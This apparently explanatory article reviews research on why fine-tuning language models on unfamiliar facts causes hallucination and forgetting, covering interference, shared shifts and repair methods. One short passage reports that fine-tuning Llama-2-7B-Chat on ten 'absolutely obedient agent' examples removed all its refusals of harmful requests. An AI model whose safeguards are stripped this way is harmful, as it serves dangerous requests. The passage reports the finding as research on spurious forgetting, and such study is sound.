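A model may recognise an answer it never produces, so an Unknown grade does not prove that the weights hold nothing about a fact. The grade was still a good guide in practice, because the model later answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whichever grade of facts it was trained on.

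Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts of the same 12 kinds, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. By 50 epochs, the model had learned everything in the set and its test accuracy had dropped, with the largest drops when the share of Unknown facts was high.

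A linear formula fits these results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. With such a set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% by the end of training. Because U rises as training goes on, the formula alone can't show whether accuracy falls because the model learns Unknown facts or because it trains for longer. But when Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown facts and trained on the rest for the same number of epochs, accuracy barely fell.

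Accuracy fell even on facts that the model had known very well. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its peak, but only 55.8% at the end of training. These errors are hallucinations in the relevant sense, because the model used to answer those questions correctly.

### Eight thousand new facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open models, with a design that separates learning a task from learning facts. Their training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They used the HighlyKnown facts to teach the model the question format without adding information, and the Unknown facts to measure how well it learns new ones. They used a third set of HighlyKnown facts, kept out of training, to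 see what happens to old knowledge.

In the first epoch or two, Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When the training data did not include the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended with held-out accuracy of 85% to 86% with the Unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

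The model lost more accuracy on facts it knew less securely. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from 64% to 43%. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The mixed data hardly affected them, but training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on them from about 16% to 5% or less. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training reinforces a way of answering that suits well-known facts and makes weakly known ones harder to recall. Leaving unfamiliar facts out of the training data therefore helps preserve accuracy on facts the model recalls easily, but reduces it on facts the model barely recalls.

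### Keeping the old facts

Developers often want a model to learn a task and don't care whether it also learns the facts in the examples. In that case, they can restrict which weights training changes. Kaplan and colleagues compared this method with several others in the smallest model.

| Training method | Held-out old facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
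| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Standard SFT without Unknown facts | 95.8% | – |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts. It answered 94.6% of the known training questions. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller groups of weights one at a time, the loss of old facts broadly tracked the number of new facts the model learned, whichever weights they changed. Attention weights can also learn new facts in larger models. In the two larger models they tested, training all the attention weights taught enough new facts to cause forgetting, so they had to restrict training to one type of attention matrix.

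Self-distillation is for developers who do want the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on the known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy of it as a "teacher". The model, now the student, then trained on all 16,000 facts with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities:

loss = task loss + λ KL(teacher ‖ student)

The penalty, weighted by λ, is the same kind of KL term that keeps a model close to its reference model in preference training. With the penalty, held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard SFT.

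The teacher doesn't know the new facts, so the two parts of the loss conflict. The penalty seems to preserve the teacher's relative weighting of plausible answers. In a related experiment, applying it to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while using 76 random tokens did nothing. Penalising changes to the weights themselves also helped little, and the best of those penalties left held-out accuracy at 82.6%.

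Bare questions and answers are not typical fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses that mention facts only in passing. They tested the fine-tuned model on the kind of facts Alpaca contains, and had a larger model judge how often the fine-tuned model's responses to 200 instructions were better than reference responses.

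| | Preferred responses | Old facts at the end | Below the best accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

The methods rank in the same order as before, but the drop is much smaller. Standard SFT scored 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. The other two methods scored above the base model, perhaps because the model had become better at answering in the expected format.

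### Three explanations

One explanation for the losses is behavioural. Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that a person who writes demonstrations for a model may know more than the model. A model that imitates confident answers it has no basis for may learn to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley.

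Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what such a habit might look like. Learning the right answer to each unfamiliar question is slow, but a model can reduce its errors sooner by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best it can do in this way is a blind guess, the one distribution P that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

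P_guess = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target for example i, and P does not depend on the question. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training data and C for the other half. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

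A model's blind guess on an unfamiliar question can also be a refusal. When Kang and colleagues set "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar trivia questions, the model gave that reply more often the less familiar a test question was. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to questions at random, familiarity made no difference. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, with the rewards determining whether the model guessed or declined to answer. If a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores −3, a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed when declining scored −3, and declined when declining scored 0.

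These experiments explain how a model responds to questions it cannot answer. They would also explain why it fails on questions it could answer before fine-tuning, but only if the habit of guessing spreads to those questions. If practice at guessing is enough to cause that spread, fine-tuning on any unfamiliar facts should cause these failures, regardless of the names of the subjects.

The network might instead lack the capacity to store more facts, so that new ones displace old ones. Damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts, again regardless of names. If the cause is interference in an associative memory, a new fact would mainly damage old facts with similar keys, so names should matter a great deal.

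### A million invented towns

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by inventing places and assigning each one a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They trained the model on one kind or the other, using between a thousand and a million places and identical question wording. The model learned all of them.

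A million name-like places cost the model 39 points of accuracy on held-out facts, but random identifiers cost it between 0 and 4 points however many there were. Replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers gave results in between. The table shows the loss from 10,000 new facts, next to the average cosine similarity between the model's internal states for the invented places and for real cities. (Two states that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1.)

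| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues measured these similarities in the base model, so fine-tuning did not create them, and a developer could in principle estimate the risk before training. They also tracked how far the internal states for held-out subjects moved during training. Learning the format moved them by about 5% with either kind of name. Learning name-like places moved them more, by about 11%, unless training used self-distillation.

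This is strong evidence that a shortage of space did not cause these losses, since a million identifiers need as much room as a million names. But a test nearer the network's limit might well show displacement too. With 200 possible countries, a million answers contain about 7.6 million bits, which is very little for a network with 1.5 billion weights.

### The push and the overlap

The associative memory from earlier gives a reason why similar names should be dangerous. Its matrix W gives answer y the score u(y)ᵀ W k(x) for subject x. Suppose that training takes one step on a new fact with subject j and answer a. The loss is −log p(a), where p stands for the softmax probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of answer y is p(y), minus 1 if y is the right answer. Training moves W in the opposite direction, so with step size η the change is

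ΔW = η (u(a) − ū) k(j)ᵀ

where ū = Σ p(y) u(y), the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. Looking up an old subject h in this change shows what the step does to its scores:

change in s(y, h) = η u(y)ᵀ(u(a) − ū) × k(j)ᵀk(h)

The part before the multiplication sign pushes the new fact's answer up and the model's current guess down. The part after it is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that push reaches the old subject.

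Invented numbers for Milan and Bergadena illustrate this. As before, let Milan's key be (1, 0) and Bergadena's (0.6, 0.8), with Italy as (1, 0), Greece as (0, 1) and only Milan's link to Italy stored, and let η be 1. Bergadena starts with a score of 0.6 for Italy and 0 for Greece, so the model gives Italy a probability of 65%. The first training step raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.65 and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount. The two keys have an overlap of 0.6, so Milan's scores change by 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. Its score for Italy falls from 1 to 0.61, and its score for Greece rises from 0 to 0.39.

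The model now gives Italy only 33% for Bergadena, so the second push is smaller, at 0.33. It moves Milan's scores by 0.20, to 0.41 for Italy and 0.59 for Greece, and the model now outputs "Greece" for Milan. If the new subject had been an identifier whose key overlaps Milan's by only 0.1, Milan would still have scored 0.92 for Italy and 0.08 for Greece after two steps. The pushes shrink as the model learns the new fact, which fits the levelling-off in the real experiments.

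With many new towns in many countries, some pushes harm Milan's link and others help it. They partly cancel, but their scatter grows with the number of towns. Treating that scatter as a bell curve, Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

P(forget h) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ), where S = Σ (k(j)ᵀk(h))²

The margin m is how far the right answer led its closest rival before fine-tuning, d is the length of the keys, and g is some decreasing function. S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects. The formula implies that a model forgets more when the new facts are numerous or similar to the old ones, and less when it was confident in the old fact. The heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts fit this prediction.

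Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to rank conditions, but it ranks them wrongly when given the similarities they measured. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000 for a typical city, while ten thousand name-like towns cannot give more than 10,000, even if every overlap were 1. The formula therefore ranks the identifiers as more harmful, but the model lost at most 4 points after training on them and about 10 after training on the towns.

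The harmful overlap must therefore be only part of what the cosine measures. The rest may come from a direction that nearly all keys share. If the new answers are spread over many countries, pushes along that direction mostly cancel. Palit and colleagues found this cancelling in a small model. They also found that the pushes add up when the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary. The model then loses access to old facts whose answers lie elsewhere in the vocabulary, though it later regains some of them. This qualifies another finding by Kaplan and colleagues, that the choice of answers hardly matters. In their tests, learning a million name-like towns lowered the model's score by 38 to 41 points, whether the towns' "countries" were real, invented or random labels. That comparison varied what the answers looked like, but not how unevenly they were distributed.

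Interference also helps explain why self-distillation works better than a penalty on the weights. Interference does damage by changing the scores of plausible answers, and the KL term penalises those changes directly. A weight penalty is the same for a change that affects Milan as for an equally large change that affects nothing the model knows.

### Confident guesses about strangers

In the example, the model initially predicted that Bergadena was in Italy, and training had to undo that prediction. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that such unfounded predictions appear as soon as a model starts to learn facts. They trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic biographies. The default dataset covered 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. During training, they also measured the model's predictions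 about people not in the data.

For a person it had not seen in training, a well-calibrated model would assign each possible employer a probability that matches how common that employer is. Early in training, the model learned these overall frequencies and nothing about individuals. Once it began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about people it had not seen, though less confident than it was about people it had seen.

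When the model was then fine-tuned on new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues argue that correcting the overconfident guesses takes many training steps, and that those steps corrupt the old facts.

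Familiarity made a large difference. Fine-tuning a model on people who appeared only rarely in its pretraining data led to no rapid collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, because attention patterns stayed stable and a toy network with no attention behaved similarly. But in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that learning new facts weakened a pretrained Qwen model's attention to the name of the person in the question. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the loss of old facts. The two studies used very different models and data, so both kinds of damage may be real.

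### Facts the model half knows

Some facts that count as unfamiliar are already partly stored in the model. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, the model's most probable answer was right for 2.8% of the terms. They counted a code as latent knowledge if the model produced it at least once in 50 random samples. A lucky guess is unlikely because the catalogue has nearly 19,000 entries.

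The model took 2.9 epochs on average to learn codes it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 epochs to learn the rest. After 20 epochs, it had learned 98% of the first group and 70% of the second. At a typical point in training, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a missing code next if it had latent knowledge of that code, after adjusting for how common the terms and codes are in the medical literature.

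Training sometimes even brought out codes that were not in the training data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. It got 22 of those right at some point, mostly ones it had latent knowledge of.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, saw something similar with ordinary questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B only on MaybeKnown facts and then graded all the facts again. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts moved to a higher grade, compared with 3% of the Unknown facts. Repeated grading moves some facts by chance, but Li and colleagues attribute much of the change to the training. About a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts moved to a lower grade.

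So part of what looks like learning a new fact is the strengthening of a weak link, as the selection view would predict. But this explains far from all of the learning, because the model also learned most of the codes for which 50 samples had shown no trace.

Latent knowledge was less useful for predicting which facts a model would lose. Before training, Llama got 43 of the gene codes right, but it later got 24 of those wrong at least once. Including a code in the training data cut that risk by about 90%. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found no protective effect of latent knowledge, but they had too few codes to rule out a large effect in either direction.

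### What is left of the guessing habit

The results with a million random identifiers are hard to reconcile with the idea that any practice at answering unfamiliar questions makes a model guess at familiar ones too. But the model may instead learn to guess about names that resemble those in the unfamiliar examples. Milan resembles Bergadena far more than it resembles Loc_fcfb46ee, so this narrower behavioural explanation also predicts larger losses when the unfamiliar names are more similar to familiar ones.

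Some damage spreads further than similar names would suggest. Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of fact absent from the training data. Learning Unknown facts about where places are could lower accuracy on questions such as who founded an organisation. The effect was weaker than on the 12 trained kinds, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, but the linear formula fitted even better. They took this spread as a sign that the model was learning to give answers not based on what it knew.

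The wording of questions may explain part of this spread. Dang and colleagues taught their model reasoning tasks that relied on unfamiliar facts, then tested it on variants that relied on known facts. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original task, 16.6 points on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 6.7 points on variants with the same meaning in different words. A guessing habit tied to certain phrases would have this effect, but so would interference, since the key depends on the question as well as the name.

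Dang and colleagues' other results are easier to explain if the model learned a habit than if it lost the facts themselves. A fairly small number of new facts did severe damage when the fine-tuning data contained no known facts of the same kind, such as where people went to university. Including some known facts of that kind prevented much of the loss. In another experiment, they trained the model on unfamiliar facts first and known facts last, with the known facts making up 20% of the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. The known facts at the end improved accuracy even on kinds of fact they did not cover. If the new facts had erased the old ones one by one, brief training on different facts should not have restored them.

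Gekhman and colleagues also tested the habit by replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" in a half-Unknown training set. Accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% from its peak to the end of training, whereas the ordinary version fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at its peak and 55.6% at the end, so its correct answers fell from about 36% of all questions to 34%. The new targets roughly halved the late decline and turned many wrong answers into refusals, but the model also gave fewer correct answers overall than the ordinary version.

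The mistakes a model makes could help separate the two explanations. If interference is responsible, a model that gets Milan wrong should tend to choose the countries of invented towns with similar names. If the model has learned to guess, its errors should follow the overall mix of countries in the training data, as Kang and colleagues' model drifted towards B and C. Ghosh and colleagues found that their models' errors contained words from similar training examples, which favours interference. However, those errors came in longer responses, and the researchers did not establish which of the facts the base model had known.

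## Whether facts that stop being recalled are erased or hidden

Experiments that teach a model thousands of unfamiliar facts are designed to cause forgetting, so they are a poor guide to how much forgetting ordinary post-training causes. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting from ordinary post-training in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared each of nearly 30 post-trained models with the version it started from, using 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks.

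### Right to wrong and wrong to right

An average score can miss forgetting, because a model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon and colleagues therefore tracked each question separately and counted how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

Guessing inflates both counts. To correct for it, they assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. Multiplying that share by the proportion of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting to expect from luck alone:

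F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from the raw share F of questions that went from right to wrong:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

The same amount is subtracted from the gains. If each question has four options and accuracy is 70% both before and after training, lucky guesses make up 10% of all answers, and F_chance is 10% × 30% = 3%.

That correction is probably too small. It treats the guesses before and after training as unrelated, but a model is likely to guess on much the same questions both times. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers throughout and guesses afresh on the other 40%. Three-quarters of its lucky guesses, or 7.5% of all questions, will then turn into wrong answers. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers when it has forgotten none.

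Real models don't make entirely new guesses each time, so the error is likely to be smaller than this. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed, provides a rough check. After correction, it showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains.

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5% | 10.5% |
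| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Light reasoning training of an assistant | s1.1 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Heavy training on maths | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Instruction tuning barely changed Llama's average score, even though about a tenth of its answers went from right to wrong and about a tenth from wrong to right. Larger models generally forgot less. Maths improved most, and the heaviest losses were in the categories Harmon and colleagues call "culture" and "knowledge". These categories measure factual recall only loosely, because "culture" consists of a sports test and a film-recommendation test, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and understanding short stories.

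Some answers also counted as lost because of their format. Models trained heavily on code sometimes buried an answer inside a program, or gave a number when the test wanted a letter. The Qwen coding models seemed to forget far more with a chat-style prompt than with one that included solved examples. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test failed to draw it out.

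### Recovery after brief retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, devised a test for surviving knowledge that doesn't show the model the answers. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions, first about those people and then about 20,000 new ones.

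The model's accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of starting to train on the new ones. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at many points in this training, trained each for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that second half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training.

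This is strong evidence that most of the facts had survived. The people are invented, so one person's birthplace gives no clue to another's. Retraining could teach the model how to answer such questions again, but the answers for the half of the people left out of the retraining had to be in its weights already.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They suggest that the model loses "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a given task, but keeps most of the knowledge. Under the implicit-inference account, fine-tuning similarly changes which task the model infers it should do.

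The same pattern appeared in a safety test. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests brought the rate back to about 99%. It seems unlikely that ten examples deleted everything the model had learned from extensive safety training, or that ten more taught it all again.

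Keeping the facts accessible during training was harder than recovering them afterwards. In the biography experiment, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on questions about the original people at 11%. Freezing the input embeddings and the lowest layers raised this to 44%, and mixing a fifth of the old questions into the training data raised it to 77%.

### Recovery without a reminder

Old facts can also return when the model trains only on new ones. Palit and colleagues trained small transformers on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half, so that, for example, people in A came from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

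In a version with the usual feed-forward layers, accuracy on group A fell to 53% by step 30. It climbed back to 93% as the model learned the new people, then slowly declined to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Accuracy on group B hardly changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy declined slowly without collapsing.

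A version without feed-forward layers fell further, to 12%, but 86% of group A's correct answers still ranked first among the answers in A's half. The model mostly still ranked the correct city above the other old cities, but it now preferred a city from the other half.

### How a shared shift hides facts

To explain the sequence, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory in which fact i has the key

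kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a direction that every key shares, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. For example, questions about hometowns share their wording but differ in the name. A matrix W₁ turns each key into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. Normalisation rescales every hidden state to the same length, and a second matrix converts the rescaled state into scores for the possible answers.

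Training on a new fact b produces an error δ_b, the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. With n new facts, the hidden state of an old fact a moves at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_bᵀk_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error. The approximation works because random directions hardly overlap in a large space, so the dot product of almost any two keys is close to α. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move together.

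How far they move depends on whether the new facts' errors point in the same direction, which is why the split between A and B matters. If every new answer lies in one half of the vocabulary, every correction moves probability towards that half, and the average error is large. If the answers are spread over both halves, the corrections mostly cancel.

The example of Milan shows how such a shift can hide a fact without deleting it. Suppose Milan's hidden state has a shared part, which gives a score to Greece, and an individual part, which gives a score to Italy. The state starts at (0, 1), so the model answers Italy. Fine-tuning on many new towns, all in Greece, shifts it to (2, 1). Normalising to length one gives (0.89, 0.45), and the model answers Greece. If the shift later shrinks to 0.5, the normalised state becomes (0.45, 0.89) and the model answers Italy again. A country that started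 with half of Italy's score would still have half of it at each step, so the old answers keep their order.

Normalisation also explains why the shift shrinks. Because the length is fixed, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part. Early in fine-tuning this helps the model with the new facts, whose individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. Palit and colleagues express the change in the size of the shift, s, as

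ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the dimension of the hidden state, and σ is the size of the individual part. The margins γ_sh and γ_ind measure how much the shared direction and the individual parts, respectively, favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions.

Only the bracketed term can change sign. At first γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so the shift grows. After the model moves its predictions into the correct half of the vocabulary, the shared direction can't help it choose among the answers there, and γ_sh falls to about zero. As the model learns the individual facts, γ_ind becomes positive and the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to shrink the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

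The timing of the recovery fits this account. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but at every low point the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. That share was higher when there were fewer new facts to learn, and the same was true in the associative memory.

### Why some of the loss remains

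The individual parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact gives each old fact a small push of its own, in addition to the shared one. No term in the equations reverses these pushes, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the associative memory got an old fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer of the new fact with the most similar key as the answer of a random new fact.

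Some of the shared shift also remains, because the pull that reverses it fades as the model stops making errors on the new facts. The second matrix also learns its own preference for the new answers, which nothing reverses. With this matrix frozen, accuracy on the old facts recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Palit and colleagues tested the two kinds of damage separately. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores raised accuracy at its lowest point from 53% to 99%. In the associative memory, blocking the shared shift throughout training prevented the collapse but not the erosion. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the old facts was 45% with the block and 51% without it.

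Reminders had a similarly limited effect when Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the associative memory's fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the other 112 facts at the low point was 50%, compared with 17% without reminders, but their final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. Retraining on some old facts can correct a problem that all the old facts share, which may be why it worked so well for Zheng and colleagues, but it does little to repair damage specific to each fact.

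### Invented people and real products

A pretrained model is a harder test, because its keys come from ordinary text and nobody designed them to share a component. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship, in OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. The model initially recalled 87% of them.

They fine-tuned it on two kinds of new facts in separate runs. In one run, it learned about 250 invented people who had been randomly assigned real employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In the other, it learned who manufactured real products, which it hadn't known before. In both runs, no new answer began with the same token as any of the old answers.

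Accuracy on the old facts rose to about 93% before it began to collapse. In most of its initial errors, the model ranked the right answer above other possible answers but ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Training on documents full of facts made it more likely to give an answer.

The old facts about invented people partly recovered as the model learned the new ones and later eroded, while those about real products kept declining. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a name reveals. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, but a car's name suggests its manufacturer. The shared direction therefore still helps the model choose among manufacturers, so training does not push the model to drop it.

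They then looked for the shift in the weights. One can write any change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The pieces run from largest to smallest. If all the new facts push in the same direction, that push should dominate the largest piece. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest piece from the change to each of 112 matrices and tested the edited model. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size.

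| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Largest piece removed | Random piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The largest piece makes up about 15% of a typical update, measured by squared size, yet removing it restored most of the lost facts in both runs. For products, the restored facts include ones that training alone never brought back. So a decline that looks permanent can be mostly a loss of access to facts the model still stores.

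At step 400, the edit also cut accuracy on the new facts, from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. It might therefore simply return the model to an earlier point in training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited product models with equal accuracy on the new facts. The edited model recalled more of the old facts in each comparison, so the edit does more than undo some of the training. When both models got 21% of the new facts right, the edited one recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 81%. At 34%, the figures were 88% and 73%, and at 66% they were 79% and 72%.

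### When a repair is evidence of survival

Subtracting part of an update uses the original weights, which contain every old fact. This repair could therefore restore a link that fine-tuning had deleted, such as Milan's link to Italy in the toy memory.

This objection applies less to Palit and colleagues' edit than to most, because they removed only one piece per matrix. One piece is too small to contain hundreds of unrelated deletions, but it can easily contain a single change that affects hundreds of facts. The objection doesn't apply to the recovery during training or to Zheng and colleagues' retraining, since neither uses the earlier weights.

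The objection applies more strongly to Abro and Tahir's *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026). They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks after every run. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 percentage points and 55 rose by at least that much. In the worst case, training a Qwen model on medical exam questions lowered its score on grade-school maths from 93.0% to 1.1%.

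Abro and Tahir split each update into the same kind of pieces, but kept the large ones and discarded the small ones, on the theory that the small ones are mostly random noise from training. For a square matrix, the cutoff was about 2.86 times the median size. This reversed 81% of the damage on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the task they had been trained for. The Qwen model regained 88% of its lost maths score. But the method removes so many pieces that it could be undoing real deletions as well as uncovering hidden abilities.

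It is also the opposite of the cut that worked for Palit and colleagues. Both results could be right, because the experiments differed. The largest pieces of an update carry what the training examples have in common. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, this included a bias towards new answers. In Abro and Tahir's, it was mainly the skill they wanted to teach. Of Abro and Tahir's 30 damaged scores, 25 were on tests of reasoning, language understanding or following instructions, not factual knowledge. Neither set of results supports a general rule about which part of an update causes forgetting.

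Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning also gives mixed results. It reversed 76% of the damage in Abro and Tahir's models, but Harmon and colleagues found that it made a Qwen coding model worse and caused another model to repeat words and phrases without reaching an answer. They suspect that heavier training had moved their models too far from the originals for averaging to work.

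### Shared shift and interference

Interference between similar names, which Kaplan and colleagues blame for most of the forgetting in their experiments, may seem to be a rival explanation. In fact, the two accounts rest on nearly the same equation. In both, a new fact pushes an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys, and that overlap has two parts:

k_bᵀk_a ≈ α + r_ab

The first part, α, is the same for every pair of facts. It multiplies the average error and moves all the old facts together. The second part, r_ab, depends on the pair and moves each old fact differently. Bergadena has a larger r_ab with Milan than a random identifier does.

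Kaplan and colleagues make a similar division in their derivation, separating a bias that fades as the model learns the new facts from a fluctuation that grows with the number of new facts and their similarity to the old ones. They varied the names, which mainly changed r, while Palit and colleagues varied the answers, which changed whether the pushes through α add up or cancel.

Both accounts can therefore be true, even within one training run. Which kind of damage dominates should depend on the training data. Kaplan and colleagues placed their invented towns in real countries, which were also the answers to old questions about real cities. Because the answers were spread over many countries, training should have produced little shift common to all of them that could later be reversed. That fits their results, in which accuracy on old facts fell and then levelled off without recovering.

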